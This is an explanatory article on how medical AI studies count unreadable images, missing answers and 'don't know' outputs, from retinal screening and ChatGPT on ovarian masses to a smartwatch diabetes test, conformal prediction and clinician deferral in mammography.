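Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures away for grading, which can take up to ten weeks. Google's software was meant to give a result in minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. Their visits continued for eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

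The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain standard, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

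In this setting, a referral for a bad photograph is a greater burden than in a town with an eye clinic, and specialists' time is scarcer. The same ungradable rate can therefore be tolerable in one programme and unworkable in another. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images. Either would raise coverage, but only a new test of accuracy could show how much more disease would be missed.

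*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) was a later, larger study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatens sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked its work. According to the abstract, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor vision, but it does not give a separate number for ungradable images. A 2026 review in *Retinal Physician* gives the share of rejected images in this study as 8% to 39%. A programme that planned for 8% and got 39% would need almost five times as many appointments for patients with ungradable images as it had planned.

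Yuan and Lee (2022) comment on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. They point out that the problems with operators, cameras and internet connections still had no validated solutions. They also say it is unproven that software is more objective than hurried staff at judging which images are ungradable.

### Results that leave the bad photographs out

Many studies of AI eye screening leave out patients whose images could not be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review, cites an earlier survey of research in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had excluded ungradable images from their results.

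Studies of IDx-DR also exclude patients with ungradable images. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients and drops the 209 (15.5%) whose images the software found inadequate. Among the rest, two specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's findings of no retinopathy. This is good evidence about negative results, but it does not cover the patients who were dropped.

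Comparing products is also difficult because each one rejects different patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with RetCAD on 758 patients, after removing 84 whose images IDx-DR had rejected, 21 more whose images RetCAD had rejected and two whom the human graders could not assess. The comparison of accuracy is fair because both programs read the same photographs, but it leaves out one of the main differences between them, which is how many patients each can read.

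The same question applies to EyeArt, a competing product from Eyenuk that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its trial, *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), tested it for more than mild and for sight-threatening retinopathy. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy* reports 96% sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy without eye drops. A clinic that wants to avoid drops also needs to know what share of patients get a result without them, since about a quarter of the patients in the IDx-DR trial got no result until they had drops.

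### Software that accepts too much

High coverage can mean that a program accepted images it should have rejected. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, one program accepted the photographs of 682 of 686 eyes (99.5%). Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts, but the program had flagged only four of the 50. It found 78.9% of the cases that needed referral and 26.5% of those with macular oedema. The ungradable photographs it accepted may explain some of the missed cases, but the published figures do not separate misses on those photographs from the rest.

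Human judgement of whether an image is gradable also depends on the rule used. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, two quality controllers rated every photograph, and the researchers classed an image as ungradable whenever the two disagreed. Requiring both to reject an image would have given a lower ungradable rate from the same photographs. A report of coverage should therefore state who or what judged images ungradable, how many attempts the operator had, and whether the patient had eye drops.

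## Chatbots and software that return no diagnosis

IDx-DR returns a fixed message when it rejects a photograph, and nobody has to interpret it. A chatbot replies in sentences, so someone has to decide whether a cautious sentence counts as a diagnosis. Some conventional programs leave most of their report empty, which raises a different problem.

### ChatGPT on 300 ovarian masses

Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, tested ChatGPT on 300 masses from women who had surgery in Bari, Italy, of which laboratory examination found 155 malignant and 145 benign. The researchers used GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website between 2 September and 13 October 2025 and entered each case once, in a new conversation. They gave ChatGPT no images. Experts with at least 15 years' experience had described each mass in standard terms, and the researchers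 typed in its structure, size and blood flow score. In a second version, they added the woman's CA125 level.

The prompt required a set format, but some replies did not explicitly classify the mass as benign or malignant. Soccio and colleagues coded these replies as inconclusive, counting 27 (9.0%) without CA125 and 13 (4.3%) with it.

The study compared ChatGPT with the experts' judgement, with ADNEX at its 10% threshold, and with the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign mass. The Simple Rules return no diagnosis when a mass has features of both kinds or of neither, as 74 of the 300 masses did.

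| Method | Malignant masses: called malignant / called benign / no answer | Benign masses: called benign / called malignant / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 145 / 10 / 0 | 117 / 28 / 0 |
| ADNEX | 152 / 3 / 0 | 72 / 73 / 0 |
| ChatGPT | 112 / 29 / 14 | 108 / 24 / 13 |
| ChatGPT with CA125 | 114 / 35 / 6 | 110 / 28 / 7 |
| Simple Rules | 83 / 21 / 51 | 117 / 5 / 23 |

The main analysis is by intention to diagnose, so it counts every missing answer as an error. A second analysis excludes missing answers. The accuracies in the last column are calculated from the counts above.

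| Method | Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, no answer counted as an error | The same, no answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 93.5%, 80.7%, 87.3% | unchanged |
| ADNEX | 98.1%, 49.7%, 74.7% | unchanged |
| ChatGPT | 72.3%, 74.5%, 73.3% | 79.4%, 81.8%, 80.6% |
| ChatGPT with CA125 | 73.5%, 75.9%, 74.7% | 76.5%, 79.7%, 78.0% |
| Simple Rules | 53.5%, 80.7%, 66.7% | 79.8%, 95.9%, 88.5% |

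The Simple Rules have the lowest accuracy of the five under one method of counting and the highest under the other. Neither ranking reflects what a careful gynaecologist would do when the rules cannot classify a mass, which is to treat it as suspicious or ask an expert. If every unclassified mass counts as suspicious, the Simple Rules have a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 80.7%, both higher than the 81.3% and 74.5% for ChatGPT without CA125 under the same policy.

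A missing answer also means something different for each tool. The Simple Rules gave no answer for 33% of the malignant masses and 16% of the benign ones, so a missing answer roughly doubled the odds of cancer. ChatGPT without CA125 gave no answer for 9.0% of each group, so an inconclusive reply did not change those odds.

Adding CA125 appears to help ChatGPT in the main analysis and harm it in the other. With CA125, ChatGPT answered 14 more cases, giving four more right answers and ten more wrong ones. The ten wrong answers did not lower its accuracy in the main analysis, which had already counted the missing answers as errors. Guessing therefore tends to score better than giving no answer in an intention-to-diagnose analysis. If ChatGPT had tossed a coin for its 27 inconclusive cases, its expected accuracy would have risen from 73.3% to 77.8%.

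With CA125, ChatGPT is as accurate as ADNEX, but ADNEX missed three cancers, while ChatGPT called 35 cancers benign and gave no answer for six more. At the 10% threshold, the net benefit is 0.480 for ADNEX and 0.463 for giving every woman advanced surgery. ChatGPT's is at most 0.406, even if every inconclusive reply leads to surgery. Soccio and colleagues call their results encouraging and suggest that ChatGPT could support less experienced examiners. The study gives little support for that, because experts supplied the descriptions.

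### An orthodontic program that left most fields empty

Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2026), in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, tested version 1.0 of Diagnocat, a commercial program that reads three-dimensional X-ray scans of the head. They used scans of 59 patients from a private dental practice. The reference standard was an orthodontist's analysis, mainly of measurements on side-view X-rays. Diagnocat reports several classifications, and it often printed "N/A" without giving a reason.

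| Classification | Patients with an answer (of 59) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skeletal class (how the jaws line up) | 3 (5.1%) | 3 |
| Vertical facial pattern | 1 (1.7%) | 1 |
| Overbite (overlap of the front teeth) | 46 (78.0%) | 16 |
| Angle class (how the back teeth meet) | 34 (57.6%) | apparently 13 |

Excluding the empty fields would give the program 100% accuracy on skeletal class, based on only three patients. Counting them as errors would give 5.1%, which measures almost nothing but coverage. Kazimierczak and colleagues therefore reported coverage, which they called completeness, as a separate result and did not calculate agreement for the two classifications with almost no answers.

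The paper reports fair agreement for overbite, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.324, but the kappa calculated from its cross-table is about 0.08. Diagnocat was right for 16 patients, while answering "normal" for everyone would have been right for 25.

According to the methods section, "N/A" counts as wrong for the Angle class, but the published accuracy of 47.5% (28 of 59) does not seem to follow that rule. The orthodontist could not assign a class to 15 patients, mostly because they lacked the molars that define it, and Diagnocat returned "N/A" for all 15. The 28 agreements appear to include these 15 patients, which leaves 13 for whom Diagnocat and the orthodontist gave the same class.

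| How "N/A" counts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right if the orthodontist also gave no class | 28 of 59 | 47.5% |
| Always wrong | 13 of 59 | 22.0% |
| Wrong, among the patients the orthodontist could classify | 13 of 44 | 29.5% |
| Left out | 13 of 34 | 38.2% |

The third row is the fairest summary of how often the software gave a usable answer when one existed. Counting the 15 empty fields as successes is defensible if the question is whether the software behaved correctly, but the result should not then be called diagnostic accuracy.

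The ovarian study is easier to reuse because it splits the missing answers by the true diagnosis. ChatGPT gave an answer for at least 91% of the masses, and the choice of rule for counting missing answers changed its accuracy by three to seven points. The orthodontic study was right to put completeness first, because when only 5% of patients get an answer, that choice determines the whole result and no single accuracy figure is informative.

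### From a sentence to a cell in the table

Some chatbot replies are harder to count than "N/A". A chatbot might reply that a mass is probably benign but that only surgery can exclude cancer, say that it cannot give medical advice, or ignore the required format so that a script finds no answer. The protocol should set the rule for classifying these replies, along with the rule for counting missing answers. The people who classify them should not know the true diagnoses, because someone who does may interpret a hedged reply generously. Soccio and colleagues state their rule and name the two people who applied it, but do not report how often the two agreed.

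Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, give a much more detailed rule. They asked seven language models for a diagnosis in 1,035 written cases, without showing answer options, and required a last line beginning "FINAL DIAGNOSIS". Their script sets aside explicit abstentions, then compares the diagnosis on that line with a hidden list of options. It accepts a match if the text similarity is at least 80 out of 100 and at least five points above the next-best option. If the script finds no clear match, they use another language model to check whether the reply names one of the listed diseases. Abstentions and replies that still match nothing count as wrong.

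In this last step, the same GPT-5-mini answers have an accuracy of 50.0% with the script alone and 75.9% with the judging model, because the script rejects many synonyms. Two physicians checked a sample of the judging model's decisions. Only 46 of their 67 ratings of accepted matches confirmed the match, and one of their 68 ratings of rejected matches found the match valid. The judging model therefore accepts too many matches. If about two-thirds of the matches it added to the script's were right, GPT-5-mini's accuracy would be about 68%. When Fang and colleagues reran the scoring on unchanged conversations, about 3% of the labels changed, although accuracy moved by less than a percentage point.

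### The prompt changes how often a model answers

In the same study, Fang and colleagues also tested a prompt that allowed the models to abstain, but not "merely because the case is difficult". GPT-5-mini abstained in 5.3% of cases, and two medical models, Google's MedGemma-27B and Med42-70B, abstained in 11.9% and 0.2%. Med42-8B abstained in 4.0% of cases when the researchers added no opinion. It abstained in 26.3% when they told it, without adding any clinical findings, that three of five clinicians favoured a particular wrong diagnosis and two the right one.

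The order in which a prompt lists the possible diagnoses can change a model's answer. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis from a cancer elsewhere. The models had to name one of the two or answer "UNSURE". On T2 scans, one type of MRI, MedGemma-27B changed its answer for 68% of patients when the prompt listed metastasis before glioblastoma. Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer for 15 of the 90 patients, in ten cases to "UNSURE". Paraphrasing the prompt changed MedGemma's answer to "UNSURE" for 15 patients.

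A study of a chatbot has to publish the full prompt, as Soccio et al. and Khoramfar et al. do. It should also repeat at least some cases with a reworded prompt, because testing only one wording can't show how much the rate of missing answers varies with the prompt.

### Two errors of abstention

Coverage records how often a system answers, but not whether it abstains on the right patients. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, measure this with two rates:

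Over-commitment = cases with insufficient evidence that get a definite answer / all cases with insufficient evidence

Over-abstention = cases with sufficient evidence in which the system abstains / all cases with sufficient evidence

Suppose the evidence is insufficient in 20 of 100 cases and sufficient in the other 80. The table compares three systems.

| System | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | Coverage |
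|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains in 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% | 80% |
| Abstains in a random fifth of all cases | 16/20 = 80% | 16/80 = 20% | 80% |
| Never abstains | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% | 100% |

The top two systems have the same coverage, but only one system's abstentions depend on the evidence. In another example, Diagnocat never assigned an Angle class to the 15 patients whom the orthodontist could not classify, so its over-commitment was zero. It returned no class for ten of the other 44 patients, an over-abstention of 23%.

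Neither rate measures whether the definite answers are right, so a report needs both rates alongside sensitivity and specificity. CliniCARE-Bench's accuracy counts a reply that no script can read as wrong, but the two rates count it as neither a commitment nor an abstention. A system that crashed on every unanswerable case would therefore have an over-commitment of zero.

CliniCARE-Bench contains 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. A system searches the record and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, four of which appear here:

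| System | Accuracy | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

All 16 systems had a higher rate of over-commitment than of over-abstention, which Chatrath and colleagues take as evidence that every system abstains too little. But the two rates are calculated over different sets of questions. The published rates are consistent with about 150 questions with insufficient evidence, where a system can over-commit, and 600 with sufficient evidence, where it can over-abstain. On those totals, GPT-5.5 committed wrongly about 58 times and abstained wrongly about 46 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro committed wrongly about 32 times and abstained wrongly about 67 times. Which error is more common in a hospital depends on the share of its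 questions that the records can answer, and the researchers chose the benchmark's mix deliberately.

Someone also has to decide when there is too little evidence for a diagnosis. Three AI systems with the full marking criteria labelled the cases, mostly by majority vote. Their labels matched a clinician's verdict in 64 of 70 checked cases, while two clinicians agreed with each other on 80% of a smaller sample. This agreement reasonably supports the labels, but versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both labelling cases and being tested, which may have favoured them.

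In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver disease, and the record contained no test of the fluid. Nobody could confirm or exclude that the fluid was infected, so the right answer was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems over-committed by giving a definite answer, with stated confidence from 78% to 100%. Seven of them treated infection as excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol answered no even though its response mentioned the missing test.

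### Removing the evidence

Researchers can create cases with insufficient evidence by removing information from scans. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every MRI slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, then asked the models the same question again. A neuroradiologist who didn't know the diagnoses reviewed 30 of the reduced scans and answered "UNSURE" for all of them. The table gives the share of patients for whom each model still named a tumour type. Contrast scans are taken after an injection that makes tumours stand out.

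| Model | Contrast scans, complete | Contrast scans, tumour removed | T2 scans, complete | T2 scans, tumour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 26.7% | 91.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.7% | 31.1% | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 97.7% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |

If the neuroradiologist's verdict holds for all the scans, the columns for reduced scans show over-commitment rates. All four models answered less often without the tumour, but MedGemma, the one medical model, still named a tumour type for three-quarters of the patients on contrast scans. The original prompt already told the models to choose "UNSURE" if the evidence was insufficient. More explicit guidance lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 26.7% to 20.0% on contrast scans and from 10.0% to 2.2% on T2 scans, and hardly changed how often it answered on complete scans.

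In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, so every other choice was wrong. On difficult published cases with three wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 chose the option to abstain about half the time when it read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" (the rate expected from blind guessing among four options), and 20% when it read "I need assistance". Part of this drop is reasonable, because a model that recognises a disease missing from the list does know the diagnosis, but it still should not choose a wrong disease. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) also removed the correct option from medical questions and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*.

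Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, deleted key clinical details from exam questions and, separately, added an option to abstain. They measured uncertainty by how many answers a model has to keep for the right one to be among them 90% of the time. For most models, adding the option raised uncertainty far more than deleting the details did. Some of the increase may occur simply because the extra option gives the model one more answer to keep.

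Their result is also relevant to the ovarian study. In the example question they print, Soccio and colleagues ask only whether a mass is "more likely benign or malignant". With "cannot tell" as a third choice, GPT-5 might well have left more than 27 of the 300 masses unclassified.

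## Adding a "don't know" answer to a wearable diabetes test

How often a chatbot abstains depends on its prompt, but if a classifier gives a probability, its developers can set the rule for abstaining, for example by replacing every answer near 50% with "don't know". *SweetDeep* (Henriques, Elhassar and colleagues, 2025) did this with a smartwatch test for type 2 diabetes. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, but the test found eight fewer people with diabetes.

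### The study

Diagnosing diabetes takes blood tests, and up to 43% of people with the disease do not know they have it. Researchers from Princeton University, the company NeuTigers and clinics in France and Algeria wanted a first check that people could do at home. Participants wore a Samsung Galaxy Watch 7 for six days and each took about 20 two-minute recordings, before and after meals. A small neural network estimated the probability of diabetes from each recording, using heart rhythm, blood pressure and body composition along with age, family history and the time of day. The test then averaged each person's probabilities and applied a 50% threshold.

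The reference standard was a set of blood tests. Participants counted as having diabetes if any test was in the diabetic range and as not having it if all were normal, which gave 123 people with diabetes and 162 without. The researchers tested the network by three-fold cross-validation. They split the 285 people into three groups of 95, trained on two groups and tested on the third, and repeated this until every group had served as the test set. No one's recordings were in both the training and test data in the same round.

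They then withheld the answer for the 27 people with a probability between 42% and 58%. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Answer for everyone | With "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| People with an answer | 285 (100%) | 258 (90.5%) |
| Accuracy | 82.5% (235/285) | 84.5% (218/258) |
| Sensitivity | 79.7% (98/123) | 81.1% (90/111) |
| Specificity | 84.6% (137/162) | 87.1% (128/147) |
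| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores for the two groups) | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Expected calibration error (average gap between predicted and observed risk) | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Of the 27 people, 12 had diabetes and 15 did not. The network's original answers were right for 17 and wrong for ten. Withholding all 27 answers improved accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and macro-F1, although nobody got a better answer. Henriques and colleagues write that the rise "does not constitute a genuine gain in model capability", because lower coverage means fewer correct detections. They also warn against directly comparing the figures with and without the withheld answers.

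The usual ways of counting inconclusive outputs show how much of the rise comes from leaving people out:

| The 27 people are | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 81.1% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Counted as positive | 82.9% (102/123) | 79.0% (128/162) | 80.7% |
| Counted as negative | 73.2% (90/123) | 88.3% (143/162) | 81.8% |
| Counted as errors | 73.2% (90/123) | 79.0% (128/162) | 76.5% |

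Only the top row has a higher accuracy than the 82.5% the network reached by answering everyone.

Counting the 27 as positive is the same as lowering the threshold from 50% to 42%. Henriques and colleagues recommend blood tests for people who get "don't know", and a positive result from a watch should lead to a blood test too. If both answers lead to a blood test, a single threshold of 42% sends the same people for testing. A "don't know" answer is useful only if it leads to different care from a positive or a negative.

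The study group also made the task easier than real screening. Most participants with diabetes were already taking medication for it, and only 24 were new cases. The researchers left 153 people with prediabetes out of the main analysis, although "don't know" seems the most fitting answer for them. The network's probabilities for this group clustered near both extremes, so many of them would have received a confident answer. The researchers also discarded recordings with too few clean heartbeats without reporting how many, so the 90.5% coverage does not include failed recordings.

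### How selective classification works

The technique is called selective classification, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. It gives each patient a confidence score, and the software withholds its answer when the score is below a cut-off. For a yes-or-no test, the score is usually the probability of the likelier answer, so someone with a 30% probability of diabetes has a confidence of 70%. The SweetDeep band corresponds to a cut-off of 58%. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017.

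Researchers judge the result by its coverage and its selective risk, which is the error rate among the patients who get an answer. To draw a risk-coverage curve, they rank the patients from most to least confident and plot the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the confidence score is useful, the error rate falls as coverage shrinks. SweetDeep's results give two points on this curve, 17.5% (50 of 285) at full coverage and 15.5% (40 of 258) at 90.5%. Leaving out 27 people at random would have removed about five errors on average, and the band removed ten. The score therefore does pick out doubtful cases, though 17 of the 27 people left out had the right answer.

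Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. This area depends on how it is calculated. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that in cross-validation, pooling the predictions of several models can give a noticeably different area from averaging the models' separate areas. Like the AUC, the area covers cut-offs that no clinic would use.

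Some studies divide the number of wrong answers by all patients, not just those who received an answer. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calls this generalised risk. Adding a "don't know" answer lowers SweetDeep's generalised risk from 17.5% to 14.0%. A weakness of this measure is that software that never answers would score zero, the best possible result.

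*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) scores a classifier by the harmonic mean of its coverage and its accuracy among the patients it answers. SweetDeep scores 0.90 without the "don't know" answer and 0.87 with it.

### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have diabetes, and a perfectly calibrated test sorts everyone into four groups:

| Probability of diabetes | People | With diabetes | Answer at a 50% threshold |
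|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 860 | 17 | No diabetes |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | No diabetes |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | Diabetes |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | Diabetes |

If everyone gets an answer, the test finds 63 people with diabetes, raises 27 false alarms and has an accuracy of 93.6%. If it answers "don't know" for the two middle groups, coverage falls to 89% and accuracy among the remaining 890 people rises to 97.8%, but the test finds only 27 people with diabetes.

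The 110 people set aside include 56 with diabetes. If all 110 have a blood test, the programme finds 83 of the 100 cases, 20 more than before. If none of them do, it finds 27. Accuracy among people who get an answer is 97.8% in both cases.

### Choosing the band from the costs

Henriques and colleagues chose their band so that no more than 10% of participants would go without an answer. They set and tested the band on the same people. Its width would be better justified if it were based on the harms of each outcome.

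Let M be the harm of a missed case, F the harm of a false alarm and T the burden of a follow-up test, all in the same units. For a person whose probability of diabetes is p, the answer "no diabetes" does an average harm of p × M, and the answer "diabetes" does (1 − p) × F. "Don't know" costs T, assuming that the person has the test and that it is always right. "Don't know" is therefore the best answer when p lies between these limits:

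Lower limit = T / M

Upper limit = 1 − T / F

Suppose a missed case is as bad as 20 blood tests and a false alarm is as bad as four. The "don't know" band then runs from 5% to 75%. Because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, a negative answer requires much stronger evidence than a positive one. Without a "don't know" answer, the same harms would give a single threshold of F/(M + F) = 4/24, or about 17%.

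Using the band of 42% to 58% implies that a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, and that a blood test is 42% as harmful as either, which is an odd assumption about a blood test.

In the example of 1,000 people, a band from 5% to 75% sets aside the same 110 people. The total harm, measured in blood tests, is 848 if everyone gets a yes or no (37 × 20 + 27 × 4) and 462 with the band (17 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 110). If none of the 110 take the blood test, the harm with the band is 1,472.

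The thyroid study instead sets the lower and upper cut-offs from NPV and PPV targets, using data reserved for that purpose. Doctors may agree on such targets more easily than on harms. However, cut-offs that meet the targets in one clinic may miss them in another with a different prevalence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the band from an error rate chosen in advance. For a 90% guarantee, it works like this:

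1. Take patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. A large result means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Put the 99 results in order and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.62.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62, or 38%.

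This test keeps both answers, which amounts to "don't know", when the probability of diabetes is between 38% and 62%. For example, it keeps both for someone with a 45% probability but only "no diabetes" for someone with 30%.

If new patients come from the same population as the 99, the answers kept will include the true one for at least 90% of patients on average. This holds however poor the classifier is, because a poor one keeps both answers more often. In conformal prediction this 90% is called "coverage", and it is different from the share of patients who get a definite answer.

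Even when the 90% guarantee holds, fewer than 90% of the definite answers may be right. A patient who keeps both answers never counts as an error, so if 400 of 1,000 patients keep both, all 100 permitted errors may fall among the other 600, an error rate of 17%. At a prevalence of 10%, a test that told everyone "no diabetes" would also satisfy the guarantee, despite missing every ill patient. Researchers can avoid this by running the procedure separately for ill and healthy patients, which gives a guarantee for each group. *Knowing When to Quit* describes newer conformal methods that instead aim for a chosen accuracy among patients who get a definite answer.

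An overall limit on the error rate can also hide large differences between diseases. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) examines software that gathers information on patients with abdominal pain until it either gives a diagnosis or leaves the case to a doctor. The method limits the error rate among all the patients it diagnoses, to 25% in this analysis.

| True condition | Patients | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among the answered |
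|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 89 | 85 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Bowel obstruction | 51 | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Biliary disease | 61 | 41 | 3 | 7.3% |
| Gastroenteritis or colitis | 44 | 32 | 6 | 18.8% |
| Pancreatitis | 36 | 27 | 9 | 33.3% |
| Diverticulitis | 26 | 18 | 9 | 50.0% |
| Nonspecific abdominal pain | 17 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| All | 324 | 255 | 42 | 16.5% |

The overall error rate is well under the limit, but half of the answers for patients with diverticulitis were wrong. The groups are too small to guarantee a separate limit for each disease at a useful coverage.

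### When the probabilities are wrong

A band around 50% identifies the uncertain cases only if the classifier is well calibrated. An overconfident classifier gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so few patients fall in the band. If a classifier's probabilities are all too high or all too low, the band contains the wrong patients.

This could easily happen to SweetDeep. In the study, 43% of participants had diabetes. If clinics used the test in a population where 10% do, and nothing else changed, people who scored between 42% and 58% would have a true risk of about 10% to 17%. People with a true risk of 50% would score about 87% and get a positive result that looks confident.

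The calibration error of 5.5% is an average over all levels of risk, so it does not show whether the probabilities are right inside the band. As a rough check, 12 of the 27 people in the band had diabetes. That rate of 44% fits a band centred on 50%, but its 95% interval runs from 28% to 63%.

### Who gets no answer

Letting a test answer "don't know" can raise its average accuracy while making it worse for some people. Suppose a test is right for 90% of people in a group of 800 and 70% of people in a group of 200.

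| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answered | 90% (720/800) | 70% (140/200) | 86% |
| "Don't know" | 100 (60 of them errors) | 50 (10 of them errors) | 150 |
| Accuracy among the answered | 97.1% (680/700) | 66.7% (100/150) | 91.8% |

In the smaller group, the test often gives wrong answers with high confidence, so most of the answers it withholds are correct. That group's accuracy falls and its members go without an answer twice as often, even though average accuracy rises by almost six points. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports this pattern and warns that it is easy to overlook. Abstention can still work well if the classifier is equally accurate in every group before any answers are withheld.

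SweetDeep returned "don't know" about equally often for people with diabetes (9.8%) and without it (9.3%). Henriques and colleagues do not break down the 27 "don't know" results by age or country. The breakdown by age matters most, because accuracy dropped to 75.4% when they removed age from the inputs.

### Handing the doubtful cases to a clinician

When a classifier used in a hospital answers "don't know", a doctor usually decides. The best-known early system of this kind is CoDoC, developed mainly at Google and DeepMind and described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023). CoDoC is a small program that sits on top of an existing classifier. It learns from the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. For each score, it estimates whether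 the classifier or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician when the clinician is. A weight sets how much sensitivity counts against specificity. The range of scores on which CoDoC defers therefore depends on the clinicians' skill as well as the classifier's uncertainty.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

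| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The abstract reports 25% fewer false alarms than double reading for the same number of cancers detected, and 66% less work for readers, but the specificities in the table imply that false alarms fell by about a fifth. For tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the software for three of five commercial products. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have given a significant gain. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical" because the researchers combined stored scores with stored opinions, and no clinician worked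 with the system.

A Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms, led by Sarah Verboom, also used stored readings. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the researchers set the cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software decided alone in the 38% of cases where it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Per 1,000 women, this combination recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, while radiologists alone recalled 23.9 and found 6.7. Younger women with dense breasts more often got an uncertain score. They lost little here because an uncertain score led to the usual double reading, but in a programme where "don't know" means another journey, they would have to make that journey more often.

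*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers live screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal, warned radiologists when they had passed over a highly suspicious one, and gave no label or warning for the rest. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). They chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the groups were not randomised, though the researchers adjusted for this.

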